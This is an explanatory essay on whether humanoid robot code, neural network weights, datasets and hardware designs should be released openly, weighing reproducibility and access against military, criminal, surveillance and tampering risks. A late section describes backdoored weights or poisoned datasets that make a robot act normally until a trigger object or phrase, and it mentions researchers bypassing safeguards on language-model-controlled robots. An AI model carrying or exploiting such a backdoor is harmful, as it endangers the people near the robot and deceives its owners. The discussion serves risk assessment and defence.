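# Publishing humanoid robot code and neural network weights: when to release openly and when national security should prevail

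## What a humanoid robot laboratory can publish

A humanoid robot has a roughly human form, usually with two legs, two arms and hands, and is built to work in places made for people. The universities and companies that develop humanoids publish much of what they make, including papers, source code (the human-readable programs that train, simulate or run a robot), weights (the numbers a neural network has learned in training, which it needs along with its code to work), recordings of people and robots performing tasks, and hardware designs for building the robot. The same walking or grasping software can be used in a warehouse, a hospital or an army, and a laboratory cannot take back a file once strangers have copied it. It therefore has to settle any security question before it publishes. The answer can differ from item to item, because a simulator, a trained network and a set of recordings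 give a recipient very different abilities.

### The layers of a humanoid's software

A humanoid runs on several programs stacked on top of one another, and the lower ones run faster. At the bottom are the motors. The Unitree G1, a light humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree that serves as the test machine for several of the releases described below, has 29 driven joints: seven in each arm, six in each leg and three at the waist. *End-to-End Language-Action Model for Humanoid Whole Body Control* (2026) gives the rule that sets the torque τ, or turning force, at each joint:

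τ = Kp (q_target − q) − Kd q̇

Here q is the joint's measured angle, q_target is the desired angle, q̇ is the joint's turning speed, and Kp and Kd are constants. The first term pulls the joint towards its target as a spring would, and the second slows it to prevent overshoot. The robot repeats this calculation 200 times a second. The formula does not deal with balance. The target angles come from the next layer up, the controller, a program or trained network that converts sensor readings into movements. In this set-up it issues new targets 50 times a second.

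A robot's sensors, motors and programs often exchange messages through shared middleware called ROS (the Robot Operating System) or its successor, ROS 2. Unitree publishes ROS packages for its robots under the BSD-3-Clause licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use, as long as the copyright notice stays in place. With such a package, the owner of a Unitree robot can read its sensors and send it commands, but still has to supply the software that computes those commands.

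Laboratories usually train a walking controller in simulation, by reinforcement learning. The network tries movements, a scoring rule rewards staying upright and going where commanded, and the training program adjusts the weights to favour movements that score well. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that researchers can train thousands of simulated robots in parallel using the chipmaker NVIDIA's open-source framework Isaac Lab with the physics engine Newton. With this kind of training code, graphics processors and an accurate digital model of a robot's body, a recipient can produce a controller for a different robot or gait. Finished weights save the recipient that work, but mostly for one body, because a network fitted to one robot's masses, leg lengths and motors may well make another robot fall over.

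Even on the right body, a controller that works in simulation can fail on the real machine. The forum post *Open Robotics in the Age of Embodied AI* (2026) promised that the same code would run unchanged in both. An engineer objected in the replies, and the post's author conceded the point. A robot's motion sensor takes a thousand or more readings a second, and its errors shift with heat and humidity. A simulation of every such effect would take too much work to write and too much computing power to run, so engineers model only the effects that matter for the task.

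The layer above the controller handles tasks. It can be a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. In GR00T N1.7, a model with three billion weights that NVIDIA (2026) released in April, a vision-language model interprets the images and the instruction and breaks the job into steps. A second network combines that result with the robot's current joint positions and produces the motor commands. Large models of this type run too slowly to keep a robot upright. In *WholeBodyVLA*, a research system for humanoids that carry and push loads, the large model issues arm movements and walking commands about ten times a second. A separately trained controller running at 50 times a second carries out the walking, so someone who downloaded only the large model could move the robot's arms but could not make it walk.

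Some newer systems, known as world action models, predict how the scene will change as well as how the robot should move, so developers can train them on ordinary video of people. NVIDIA announced one, GR00T 2, on 9 November 2026. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports its results on 50 tasks that the target robot had never performed. Average success was 40% with no demonstration, 71% after one demonstration per task and 95% after five. The five demonstrations amounted to less than three minutes of robot data, and tuning took about half an hour on one RTX 5090, a desktop graphics card. Developers must still collect some general data on the target robot's movements first, and the figures come from NVIDIA's own experiments. If the results hold elsewhere, anyone who already has a suitable robot set up could teach a downloaded model a new task in an afternoon.

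The two main kinds of demonstration data are teleoperation recordings, in which a person steers the robot while a computer logs the camera images and joint movements, and first-person video of people working with their hands. In May 2026 Unitree had 64 datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, including recordings of its G1 robot making a bed and loading a washing machine. A recipient who has the code and the computing power can use a dataset to train or tune a model, but the dataset alone cannot run a robot. Robot recordings help most when the recipient's robot resembles the one in the recordings.

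Robot recordings are also slow to make. 智东西's *不只强在硬件！宇树6B具身大脑拿下7项开源SOTA，对标GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calculates that the 2,500 hours behind one Unitree model equal more than 100 days of continuous recording by one robot, and argues that such data stay scarce even after a company publishes its weights. Human video is easier to collect, and NVIDIA found that average task completion more than doubled when it increased its model's training video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours.

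Hardware designs help recipients who have no robot. Hugging Face's *LeRobot Humanoid* (2026) presents a two-legged robot whose parts, many of them 3D-printed, cost about $2,500. The release includes the printable files, a parts list, wiring and assembly instructions, control software and training environments. It does not yet include an upper body. Builders need experience with robotics hardware. Before they run a learned controller, they have to calibrate the robot, test it with the motors turned down and fit a reliable power cutoff.

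### Open source, open weights and working packages

Developers use "open" to mean different things. Open source work comes under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Open weights are weights that anyone may download, whether or not the training code and data are also public. Unitree's vision-language-action model UnifoLM-VLA-0 has open weights but is not open source. In January 2026 Unitree (2026) published the weights and the code for training and running the model, which gives recipients most of what they need technically. But the model page, Unitree's *UnifoLM-VLA-0* (2026), puts the model under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use and requires anyone who shares an adapted version to keep the same terms. NVIDIA adopted looser terms for GR00T N1.7. NVIDIA's *EARLY ACCESS* notice says the new licence permits production use, which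 removes a barrier for companies that had tested GR00T only in research or prototypes.

Hardware needs its own licence. *Open Robotics in the Age of Embodied AI* points out that Apache 2.0, a common software licence, does not properly cover circuit boards and mechanical drawings. Its author uses Apache 2.0 for code, the hardware licence CERN-OHL-P for designs and a Creative Commons licence for documentation.

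How much a recipient can do also depends on how finished the material is. To use a method described in a paper, a reader has to write the software, collect the data, train the network and work out any details the paper omits. A working package has most of this done. For example, the Physical Superintelligence Lab's repository for its model Ψ0 contains installation commands, steps for tuning the model to the G1 and a low-level controller for the legs. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, call a theoretical paper less "misuse ready" than a mature software package, because misusing the paper would take more effort. They add that without testing and documentation, even experts may struggle to reuse public code.

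Righetti and Boulanin are concerned with dual-use technology. The US Office of Technology Assessment coined the term in the 1990s for technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction and also have peaceful purposes. In export control, it now commonly means technology with both civilian and military uses. Righetti and Boulanin use a broader sense, found in wider debates, that covers any harmful use the makers did not intend. Humanoid software easily fits the export-control definition, since a controller that lets a robot carry boxes up a staircase also lets it carry ammunition. The label alone is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a particular release is, and Righetti and Boulanin caution that military use is not necessarily misuse.

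### Why nobody can recall a download

When a company keeps a model on its own servers, users send in images and instructions and receive outputs. The company can change the model, refuse a request or close an account. Downloaded weights are an ordinary file. Under NVIDIA's instructions for GR00T N1.7, users start the model on their own machine and send queries to it there. Those copies would keep working even if NVIDIA deleted its download page.

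Copies also spread quickly. EgoHand, an NVIDIA model that reconstructs hand movements in three dimensions, had more than 40,000 downloads in its first two weeks, according to Docca. By April 2025, other GitHub users had made 314 copies of a single Unitree repository. Recipients can tune or compress what they download and pass on the altered version. A developer who finds a dangerous flaw can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. A licence helps somewhat, but the developer can enforce it only against violators it can identify and sue, and Creative Commons licences are irrevocable for everyone who keeps to their terms.

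### What developers release and what they hold back

A laboratory can announce an open model well before it releases all the files. On 10 September 2026 Unitree declared its new humanoid model, UnifoLM-WLA-1.0, completely open source, as 凤凰网科技's *宇树科技开源UnifoLM-WLA-1.0具身基座模型* (2026) reported. 电科技's *宇树开源了新大脑，机器人开始先预判再动手* (2026) reported that by 14 September people could download a reasoning model, the weights of the main network, and datasets. The code for further training and the weights called WLA-Base were still planned for later release.

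The model's main network interprets the scene and represents movements as discrete codes. An additional network, the action expert, turns those codes into continuous movements that motors can follow. Recipients in mid-September therefore had the part that interprets a scene but not the complete model needed to move a robot. Unitree had tested the 64 tasks only on its own G1 robot, so the model's performance on other makers' robots was unknown.

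NVIDIA took a similar course with GR00T 2. By mid-November it had published 100,000 hours of first-person video, about a quarter of the human video used in training. 易 reports that the company planned to release the weights, code and adaptation methods in December. Maldonado (2026) notes in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* that the weights still had no stated licence on 18 November. On 1 December NVIDIA again presented GR00T 2 as an open model.

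"Open" has an even looser meaning in hardware. The "open" reference humanoid that NVIDIA (2026) announced in June combines a Unitree H2 Plus robot, hands from Sharpa and an NVIDIA computer with the GR00T software. A laboratory would buy those components, whereas it could print many of the LeRobot Humanoid's parts itself.

X-Humanoid, a state-backed centre in Beijing, released a broader software bundle in December 2025. RoboHorizon's *X-Humanoid Open-Sources XR-1 Embodied AI Model* describes a vision-language-action model, a dataset of more than 300,000 recorded task attempts and a library of digital objects for simulation. The model works on a two-armed Franka system and on X-Humanoid's own Tien Kung humanoids.

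| Release | Published | Held back or still to come | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 (April 2026) | Weights and code | Training video not part of the announcement | Commercial use allowed |
| GR00T 2 (November 2026) | 100,000 hours of human video | Weights, code and adaptation methods, planned for December | None stated for the weights by 18 November |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 (January 2026) | Weights, training code and code for running the model | Nothing on Unitree's release checklist | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 for the model |
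| UnifoLM-WLA-1.0 (September 2026) | Reasoning model, main network's weights, datasets | Further-training code and WLA-Base weights | CC BY 4.0 for HIW-500, a training dataset with over 500 hours of robot recordings from real homes |
| XR-1 (December 2025) | Model, dataset and simulation objects | Nothing reported | RoboHorizon names none |
| LeRobot Humanoid (May 2026) | Hardware files, control software and training environments | Upper body, not yet integrated | Not given in the announcement |

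OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, do not release the weights of their leading general models, which have begun to control robots. 易 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 74.8% of the tasks in RoboLab-120, a simulated test, and outscored several specialised robot models. The model took an average of 18.56 seconds to compute each action, far too long for real-time control. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on 42 simulated two-armed tasks.

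Unitree holds some models back too. Humanoid.guide notes that the company had published neither code nor weights for UnifoLM-OminiA-0.3, a model Unitree demonstrated adjusting a bed and identifying medicine packages. The September release also omitted UnifoLM-X2-1.0, the model behind a video in which a G1 blocks a human boxer's punches and hits back. 电科技 gives no reason for the omission, and commercial caution would explain it just as well as worry about misuse.

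### Four items from an invented laboratory

Suppose a university laboratory works with a few humanoids the size of the G1 and has four items ready to publish. Each item resembles things that real groups release.

Item (a) is a walking controller that crosses uneven ground and recovers from pushes. The laboratory would publish the weights, the simulation code and the training code. Someone with the same robot could get it walking after calibration and careful testing. Someone with a different robot would need to retrain the controller on a digital model of it. The training code makes this much easier than the weights alone would.

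Item (b) is a vision-language-action model for manipulation, which lets a robot pick up, carry and put away objects on written instructions. To use it, a recipient needs a robot with suitable arms and hands, a capable graphics card and some demonstrations on that robot. The laboratory built the model by tuning someone else's open weights, so it must also check the licence terms of those weights. If it had started from UnifoLM-VLA-0, it could share the result only under the same non-commercial licence.

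Item (c) is the dataset used to train that model. It contains camera images and joint movements from several hundred hours of teleoperation. A recipient would have to train a model on this data to get working robot behaviour.

Item (d) is a program that coordinates several robots by dividing a job among them, assigning each one a destination and keeping their paths from crossing. It is ordinary source code with no trained weights. To use it, a recipient needs several robots that can already move by themselves. Because the program sends destinations and leaves the joint angles to each robot's own controller, it depends less on the humanoid body than the other three items. With modest changes it could direct wheeled vehicles or drones.

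## The case for publishing code and weights by default

A laboratory that publishes by default releases a file unless someone gives a good reason to withhold it. Robotics has mostly worked like this. Righetti and Boulanin take the military risks seriously but still hold that papers, software and teaching material should stay openly accessible, and that closing research indiscriminately would do great damage. Four arguments support the default. Some justify releasing trained weights, while others justify only publishing papers or source code, or giving an auditor access.

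### Reproducing a result

Other researchers can build on a robotics result with confidence only after someone outside the original laboratory has confirmed it. Almost everyone accepts this, but there is disagreement about whether confirmation requires the code and weights.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) uses success rates from earlier replication work, which were 86% for AI papers that share both code and data and 33% for those that share only data. These figures are not specific to robotics, and they show only a correlation, since careful teams may be more likely both to share their code and to get sound results. *Position* (2026) found that a significant number of machine-learning papers share training code but not trained weights.

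Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *vla-eval*, tried to reproduce the published scores of six vision-language-action systems for robots on three simulated tests. Most scores came out close to the published ones, but the team could test a model only where someone had published weights for that test. Small details of the code also had large effects. When the team fed one model the wrong source of data about the robot's own position, its success rate fell from 97.8% to 42%. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 scored zero on one test because it expected an input that existed only in an internal version of the simulator, so someone with the weights alone could easily have concluded that the model did not work. After the team rebuilt that input, the model reached 59.7%, still eight points below the published score.

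A laboratory that wants others to reproduce its physical tests has to publish camera positions, calibration and preprocessing code as well as weights. For *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues designed a test rig with one small robot arm, two cameras and a light box, and a newcomer built a second one at another location from their instructions. They ran four models on the second rig, in 360 trials in all. On the ten tasks the models had trained for, every model's average success rate was within about one percentage point of its result on the original rig. When the team moved the wrist camera two centimetres to the left, the best model's success rate at folding a towel dropped from 100% to 40%. The tests covered only tabletop tasks with one type of arm, but they support the conclusion of *Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) that weights do not fully specify how a robot will behave.

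Released weights also let outsiders correct inflated claims. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) tested the official weights of three models that had scored above 90% on LIBERO, a popular simulated test, and showed that those scores largely reflected memorization. When the scenes were changed slightly, success fell to zero in some cases. Models reached for a bottle that the researchers had removed, and they made almost the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters.

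The strongest objection is that outsiders can test a model without having its weights. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), developers host their models on their own servers. Evaluators at seven universities sent camera images from their robots to the servers, received movements in return and compared two models at a time without knowing which was which. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,699 such comparisons at 124 sites in September and October 2026. Evaluators could test GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 this way even though the three models were available only through their developers' servers. Those models often matched or beat the specialised robot models, although no system completed more than 13% of its attempts in any category of task.

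Network delay limits hosted testing, though. Atreya and colleagues found the delay negligible for the mostly static tasks they studied, but they expect more dynamic tasks may need a model that runs on site. A walking controller that issues 50 targets a second has 20 milliseconds for each, which leaves little time for a round trip to a distant server.

Researchers also learn little from hosted tests about how well a model adapts. Nguyen and colleagues used 100 demonstrations per task to tune five models with downloadable weights, but did not tune the three hosted models. A model's rank before tuning poorly predicted its rank afterwards. On the Unitree G1, no tuned model completed any of the five tasks, and average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%. The team needed the weights to obtain this valuable independent evidence about humanoids.

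Reproducibility is therefore a strong reason to publish code and set-up details for almost any result. The same reason applies to weights when the model runs too fast for remote testing, or when the claim is that other people can adapt the model.

### Finding faults

Outsiders can find faults only in what they can inspect. Hugging Face's *Why I Believe Open Robotics Makes Us Safer, Not Less Safe* (2026) argues that researchers, regulators and journalists can examine a robot's software if it is open, but otherwise have to take the manufacturer's word. The essay's model is cryptography, where designers publish their algorithms and invite everyone to attack them.

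The best-known test of the idea on a humanoid involved a mostly closed product, the Unitree G1. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025), working for the robot security company Alias Robotics, took the robot apart, analysed its stored files and programs, studied its encryption and monitored its network traffic. In a ten-minute recording, he captured the contents of messages the robot was sending to outside servers, which he located in China's network infrastructure. The messages reported battery charge and temperature, the tilt of the body, joint motor positions and temperatures, running programs, and processor and memory use. The robot's settings scheduled a report every five minutes. He found no consent step, no notice to the user and no way to opt out.

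He also concluded that the robot transmits audio, visual and spatial data, and he called it a Trojan horse for surveillance. The evidence for these transmissions is indirect. The microphones and camera send data to programs inside the robot, and the software includes a component that can stream video to the cloud, but the messages he described contained only status data. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a companion paper, concedes that the limited inspection could not confirm the surveillance channels.

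The study's own figures are also evidence against live video. It reports 187,378 bytes sent to the main server in ten minutes, or about 2.5 kilobits a second. That is far too little for a video stream, and about 400 times less than the 1.03 megabits a second the study gives for the same connection. Unitree says connected robots send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the local region, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics addresses robot security flaw update imminent*. This roughly fits the data Mayoral-Vilches captured but contradicts his account of where it went.

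Mayoral-Vilches also found weaknesses in the encryption and the protection of stored files, and concluded that an intruder could use the robot to attack other systems. Even so, he thought its security design was probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot so far, and graded it B+ in one chapter and B in another.

The study only partly supports the argument. An outsider found faults in closed software, so inspection does not strictly require publication. But he needed a robot to dismantle, he could not break one layer of the encryption, and the most serious question, whether the robot sends out sound and pictures, went unanswered. The source code of the reporting programs would have helped greatly to answer it. Neural network weights would not have helped, because the faults lay in the ordinary programs around the network. An auditor with confidential access to the source code could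 have done the same job.

Closed software also leaves owners dependent on the manufacturer for repairs. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that two researchers had found an apparent backdoor in Unitree's Go1 robot dog that let outsiders spy on customers. Unitree announced on 29 September 2025 that it had finished most of its fixes for a later set of problems. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, Mayoral-Vilches complained that the company had ignored earlier reports. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) described two more flaws in August 2026, when it was not yet confirmed which software versions fixed them.

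Published code may go unchecked. Righetti and Boulanin cite XZ Utils, a compression tool distributed with the Linux operating system. Unknown actors tried to insert a backdoor into it, even though anyone could read the code. Two open-source foundations then urged the maintainers of other projects to guard against similar attempts. An open project that accepts contributions from strangers can receive malicious code or poisoned training data.

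Righetti and Boulanin, citing a 2022 review by Mayoral-Vilches, report that most surveyed users of the Robot Operating System and its industrial version admit to investing too little in the security of their applications. The survey records users' opinions of their own efforts, so it cannot show how many robots are insecure. But it does give reason to doubt that thousands of users are checking the shared code. A paid auditor with private access may well find more flaws than members of the public who are free to inspect the code but don't have time.

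A trained network has to be examined differently, because nobody can find its faults by reading its weights. Zhou and colleagues found faults by running the models in altered scenes. Because the weights were open, they didn't need the owner's cooperation, as they would have with a hosted model. This matters most when the results are likely to embarrass the owner.

### Spreading capability beyond a few firms

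The third argument for publishing is that it spreads control of robots. The Hugging Face essay describes a future in which a few companies control the robots in homes, farms and hospitals through central services that nobody else can examine. If one service failed or changed its terms, every robot that relied on it would be affected. On this view, published designs and models let universities, small firms and poorer countries build their own robots.

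Prices give some support for publishing by default. Hugging Face's legs-only robot costs a builder less than a sixth of the price that OODA Loop's *This humanoid robot is cheaper than rivals and full of security flaws* gives for a G1. Robots without legs are cheaper still. *Open Robotics in the Age of Embodied AI* describes the 3we, a wheeled platform its author developed, which costs under $500 to reproduce. The paper argues that at this price a laboratory can buy ten robots for an experiment without applying for a grant.

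| Platform | Approximate cost | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3we | Under $500 in parts | Wheeled robot to assemble |
| VLA-REPLICA rig | $1,050 | One small arm, cameras, light box and test objects |
| LeRobot Humanoid | $2,500 in parts | Two legs to print and assemble, no upper body |
| Unitree G1 | $16,000 in September 2025 | Complete humanoid, ready to use |

The comparison understates the relative cost of the open designs, because the G1's price includes arms, a body and assembly. Closed products can also widen access. The G1 is a commercial product with proprietary control software, and OODA Loop describes it as cheap enough for universities, robotics clubs and start-ups. Mass production may have put more humanoids into laboratories than any open design has. One engineer replied to the 3we post that open hardware usually lags behind the state of the art, and the post's author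 accepted the trade-off.

The argument is stronger for weights, because few laboratories can afford to train a large model from scratch. Huang and colleagues trained nine models on the same 500 demonstrations, a number that a small laboratory can record. The best of the three models that started from scratch succeeded in 21% of trials on the tasks they had trained for, while the best of the six that started from released weights succeeded in 53%. The models also differed in design, so the weights may not account for the whole gap, but five of the six beat every model trained from scratch.

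Released weights, however, help every recipient. Righetti and Boulanin warn that open robotics lowers the barriers for governments and armed groups that want robots for military or harmful purposes, and an armed group with 500 demonstrations would get the same head start as a university. The added risk depends partly on whether the group could get an equally good model elsewhere. Making a capability easier to acquire is therefore both the strongest reason to release weights and the greatest source of risk.

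### Code without a robot

Defenders of openness reply that software alone does not give anyone a robot. The Hugging Face essay points out that people can download code in seconds, but not motors, batteries, factories or engineering skill. In biology, it argues, the most effective control is screening by the companies that make genetic sequences to order, rather than restrictions on what scientists publish. By analogy, governments should control dangerous robots at the point where people obtain physical parts.

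The test results partly support this. RoboColosseum used G1 robots, downloaded weights, 100 demonstrations for each task and trained operators, but recorded no completed task. Someone who wants to misuse a manipulation model faces the same difficulties with cameras, calibration and tuning. These difficulties reflect the technology of 2026, though, and better models will reduce them.

Righetti and Boulanin give the strongest answer to this argument. They observe that only a few well-resourced actors, such as states, can produce nuclear or biological weapons, whereas any motivated person or group can build a mobile weapon from open designs, open software and ordinary commercial parts. The comparison with biology also fails because robot purchases are harder to screen. A company that makes genetic sequences can screen each order, but the builder of a LeRobot Humanoid prints many of the parts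 and buys the rest from ordinary suppliers, so a government could not place a similar check on any single seller. And hardware is no longer a barrier for an army that already owns humanoids, so software may be what it lacks.

The hardware barrier also conflicts with the argument about spreading capability. If open designs make robots cheap enough for any university, they make them cheap enough for many other people, which lowers the barrier. Nobody can rely fully on both arguments. The barrier is a reason to worry less about releasing papers, training methods and general code, which leave the recipient with a lot of work. It is much less reassuring when the release is finished weights for a robot that anyone can buy for $16,000. In either case, the barrier only answers an objection to release and is not itself a benefit of releasing.

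### Public benefits and commercial motives

Many of those arguing for or against openness have a commercial interest in the question. Hugging Face, whose employee wrote the essay, runs the LeRobot project and hosts other developers' models. NVIDIA gives away GR00T and sells the computers that run it. The 3we post describes a plan to keep an open version of the platform permanently and sell commercial licences to organisations that want other terms. Alias Robotics, whose study found security lacking, works in the security field.

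Companies also profit from secrecy. Mayoral-Vilches sees Unitree's elaborate encryption partly as an investment in protecting its intellectual property. Righetti and Boulanin want clear rules for any system that screens publications, so that laboratories, companies and governments cannot use it as a pretext for withholding their research.

A commercial motive does not make an argument wrong. NVIDIA's weights are just as useful to a tester whether the company released them out of generosity or to sell chips. But the public-interest case rests only on benefits to people who buy nothing from the publisher, and it weakens when a release leaves out what they need. The non-commercial licence for Unitree's UnifoLM-VLA-0, for example, lets researchers check and adapt the model but does not let a small company build a product on it. Similarly, a company that cites security as a reason for secrecy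 should be able to name the harm it expects to prevent, other than its own lost sales.

### What the arguments support for the four items

Reproducibility is a reason to release the weights of the invented laboratory's walking controller, item (a), along with its training and simulation code. Outsiders need the weights because testing the controller remotely would be too slow for a robot that has to keep its balance, and they need the training code to try the method on another body. Hardware would be only a modest barrier, since the controller fits a robot of a common size.

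The main reasons to publish the weights of the manipulation model, item (b), are to let others adapt it and to spread capability. The laboratory could get an independent score without releasing the weights, by hosting the model and letting evaluators send it images. But if it claims that others can tune the model to their own robots, they need the weights, camera positions and calibration procedure to do so.

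The dataset, item (c), helps others repeat the training and look for recording errors that would be hidden in a finished model. Nguyen and colleagues released their demonstrations for all 20 tasks. They also blurred faces in their evaluation recordings, and the laboratory should do the same if its cameras captured people.

Reviewers can read the source code of the coordination program, item (d), directly. Others could confirm much of the result from a detailed paper and a simulation, and an auditor could check the code in private. The hardware barrier protects least against misuse of this item, because the program could direct drones or wheeled robots that cost far less than a humanoid.

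## How a published robot model could cause harm

Whether a published robot model leads to harm depends on who gets it, what the files let them do and what else they need. Righetti and Boulanin name military operations, terrorist attacks, crime and surveillance as the main ways people could misuse open robotics. They also warn that robot data and models may endanger the people who download them, because someone may have tampered with the files. Most precedents involve drones. Soldiers and armed groups have used open drone software for years, while humanoids are only now entering military trials.

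### Armed forces

An army usually has money, engineers and machines already. A release saves it development work, but it still has to supply the robots, communications, testing and any weapons. For example, the open middleware ROS was intended for civilian use, but according to Righetti and Boulanin it now supports military robots through a branch called ROS-M. Military engineers who use ROS still have to build the vehicle and write the software that controls it.

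Open-source drone software is already used in weapons. In July 2022 a Ukrainian soldier attached a munition to a racing drone bought online and flew it into a hut with Russian soldiers inside. Euromaidan Press (2024) dates the military use of FPV (first-person view) drones, which a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera, from that flight. Many of these drones run Betaflight, an open-source program that reads the sensors and adjusts the motors to keep the drone stable. Righetti and Boulanin, citing a Forbes article of February 2024, report that Ukrainian drone makers use Betaflight widely in one-way attack drones.

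Russian forces use the same code. *How software modifications affects drone warfare*, written by a master sergeant in the Swedish Armed Forces and published by the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, reports that the overwhelming majority of drones on both sides rely on open software such as Betaflight and ELRS, which handles the radio link between pilot and drone. In 2024 a Russian group that began by collecting donations for army units started modifying ELRS. Its version offered more radio frequencies, resisted Ukrainian interference better and kept drones in the air longer after they lost contact. It also stopped pilots from switching off the motors in flight, which led to some injuries. New versions came out every month or even every two weeks, apparently in response to reports from the front. The author counts at least 25 modified builds, not including Ukrainian ones.

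The original ELRS developers included a safety cut-off and kept radio settings within peacetime rules. Other people then edited the source code to remove both restrictions. A robot laboratory should expect the same to happen to any speed limit or emergency stop that exists only in its published software.

Ukraine also used ArduPilot, open-source autopilot software popular with hobbyists, in Operation Spider Web, its attack on Russian air bases in June 2025. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* put the damage at a third of Russia's strategic long-range bombers. Some people in the open-source world do not regard this as misuse. In *Open source drone warfare and vibe coding on the battlefield* (2025), OpenUK's chief executive, Amanda Brock, said that Russia would have used those planes to attack and kill Ukrainians. Whether a laboratory counts the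 operation as a harm may depend on whether it objects to all military use or only to aggression.

These precedents all involve ordinary source code. The closest precedent for trained weights is Llama, Meta's family of downloadable language models. Righetti and Boulanin note that the American and Chinese militaries reportedly both use it. An army can easily adopt open weights and still get a poor tool. Righetti and Boulanin's source for the American case, an Intercept article from November 2024, describes a military chatbot whose advertising showed it giving "worthless" advice on airstrikes.

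### Armed groups and criminals

A small armed group has less money and fewer engineers than an army, so it benefits more from finished, well-explained software. Righetti and Boulanin report that armed groups such as Islamic State have used commercial drones with open-source software for almost a decade, and name QGround as one of the programs. The groups bought the drones and downloaded the software, but had to supply the explosives and operators themselves. CTC Sentinel (2025), the journal of the counter-terrorism centre at West Point, describes small commercial drones used by violent extremists as a rapidly growing threat because they are affordable, easy to get and easy to adapt.

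A group that wanted to use a humanoid in the same way would need to buy or build one, get a controller working on it, keep it charged and steer it to the target, probably by radio. A commercial drone could cover the distance faster and for less money. A robot that could enter a building and carry things out would be useful to a thief, but current manipulation models would fail at most of the job.

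### Surveillance

A government agency, a company or a private individual could use a published model for spying. Righetti and Boulanin think it is easy to foresee that open software for camera-based navigation could be used for drone surveillance as well as drone strikes. A published model could help a robot move through a building and recognise what is there. The spy would still need to get a robot into the building and the recordings out. A humanoid is also easy to notice, and a hidden camera costs far less.

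Robots already in people's homes and workplaces are a more realistic concern. However, the manufacturer's own programs sent the G1's status reports every five minutes, and publishing a walking model does not give anyone access to other people's robots. A laboratory's dataset could harm privacy more directly. Recordings from real homes can show faces, possessions and the layout of rooms, and anyone can download and view them without owning a robot.

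### Poisoned data and altered weights

The victims in this case are the people who use the release. An attacker could add corrupted recordings to a dataset that accepts contributions, or alter a model's weights and upload the result under a similar name. The attacker would need only an account on a sharing site and enough skill to hide the change from ordinary tests, and would not need a robot. A robot running a model with such a fault might work normally until it encountered a particular object or phrase, then move in a way its owner did not expect. A hidden fault is more physically dangerous in a humanoid than in a language model, because the robot could drop a load on someone or fall on them.

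Righetti and Boulanin present data poisoning as a possibility but give no example of it in robotics. Their nearest case is the attempted backdoor in XZ Utils, which is conventional software and easier to inspect than weights. They also cite researchers who bypassed the safeguards on robots controlled by language models.

A laboratory can reduce part of this danger by publishing a digital fingerprint of each file, which lets recipients check that they have the original. A fingerprint does not protect recipients if the bad data entered before the laboratory trained its model. This limit applies to item (b) in the running example, because the laboratory built its manipulation model on somebody else's weights and would pass on any fault they contained.

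### Military trials of humanoids in 2026

The American start-up Foundation Future Industries sent two of its Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine in February 2026. Ukrinform's *Ukraine receives humanoid robots for testing in combat conditions* reported that they would begin with reconnaissance at the front. They mostly carried supplies in dangerous areas instead, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots*. Each could carry about 20 kilograms, was not waterproof and lacked the battery life for large-scale use. Humanoid.guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles* states that the MK-1 has no battery at all and cannot get up after a fall.

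In November the company presented a successor. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) describes a robot that is protected against rain and dust and can carry 91 kilograms. The company also says that the robot's control system may need only 60 demonstrations to learn a task. It plans early production at the start of 2027, although it ran short of cash in late October and paid its staff late. The company wants a human to make the final decision to use force, but does not rule out armed versions if the US military asks for them. Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026) reported the company's forecast that humanoids may become weapons by 2027, but the company has $24 million in US military research contracts and a strong interest in winning more.

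The US Army ran its own humanoid competition, xTechHumanoid. Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Selects Five Winners in Humanoid Robot Competition* (2026) reports that 103 applicants entered and nine finalists demonstrated their technology at the Quantico marine base on 9 and 10 September. The Army had offered $75,000 each for up to two complete humanoids and $30,000 each for up to three subsystems, according to its article *xTechHumanoid competition militarizes humanoid technology for Soldiers*. Of the five winners, only the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition presented a full robot, Alex, which has some ballistic protection. Two of the other four work on storing or generating power. These choices suggest that the Army sees energy as at least as pressing a problem as software.

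China's programme is the most relevant to laboratories that publish, because it works on many of the same problems. AsiaOne's *From dance floor to war* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 100 Chinese military procurement notices, studies, patents and other documents. Reuters found that military institutions were testing humanoids against battlefield requirements and trying to acquire both robots and the technology to train them. The work concentrated on perception, manipulation and training data, which are also the subjects of many open releases. Reuters found no evidence of an armed humanoid in an operational Chinese unit, and described the robots as energy-hungry and unreliable outside controlled demonstrations. The review does not show that any particular open release was used in the programme.

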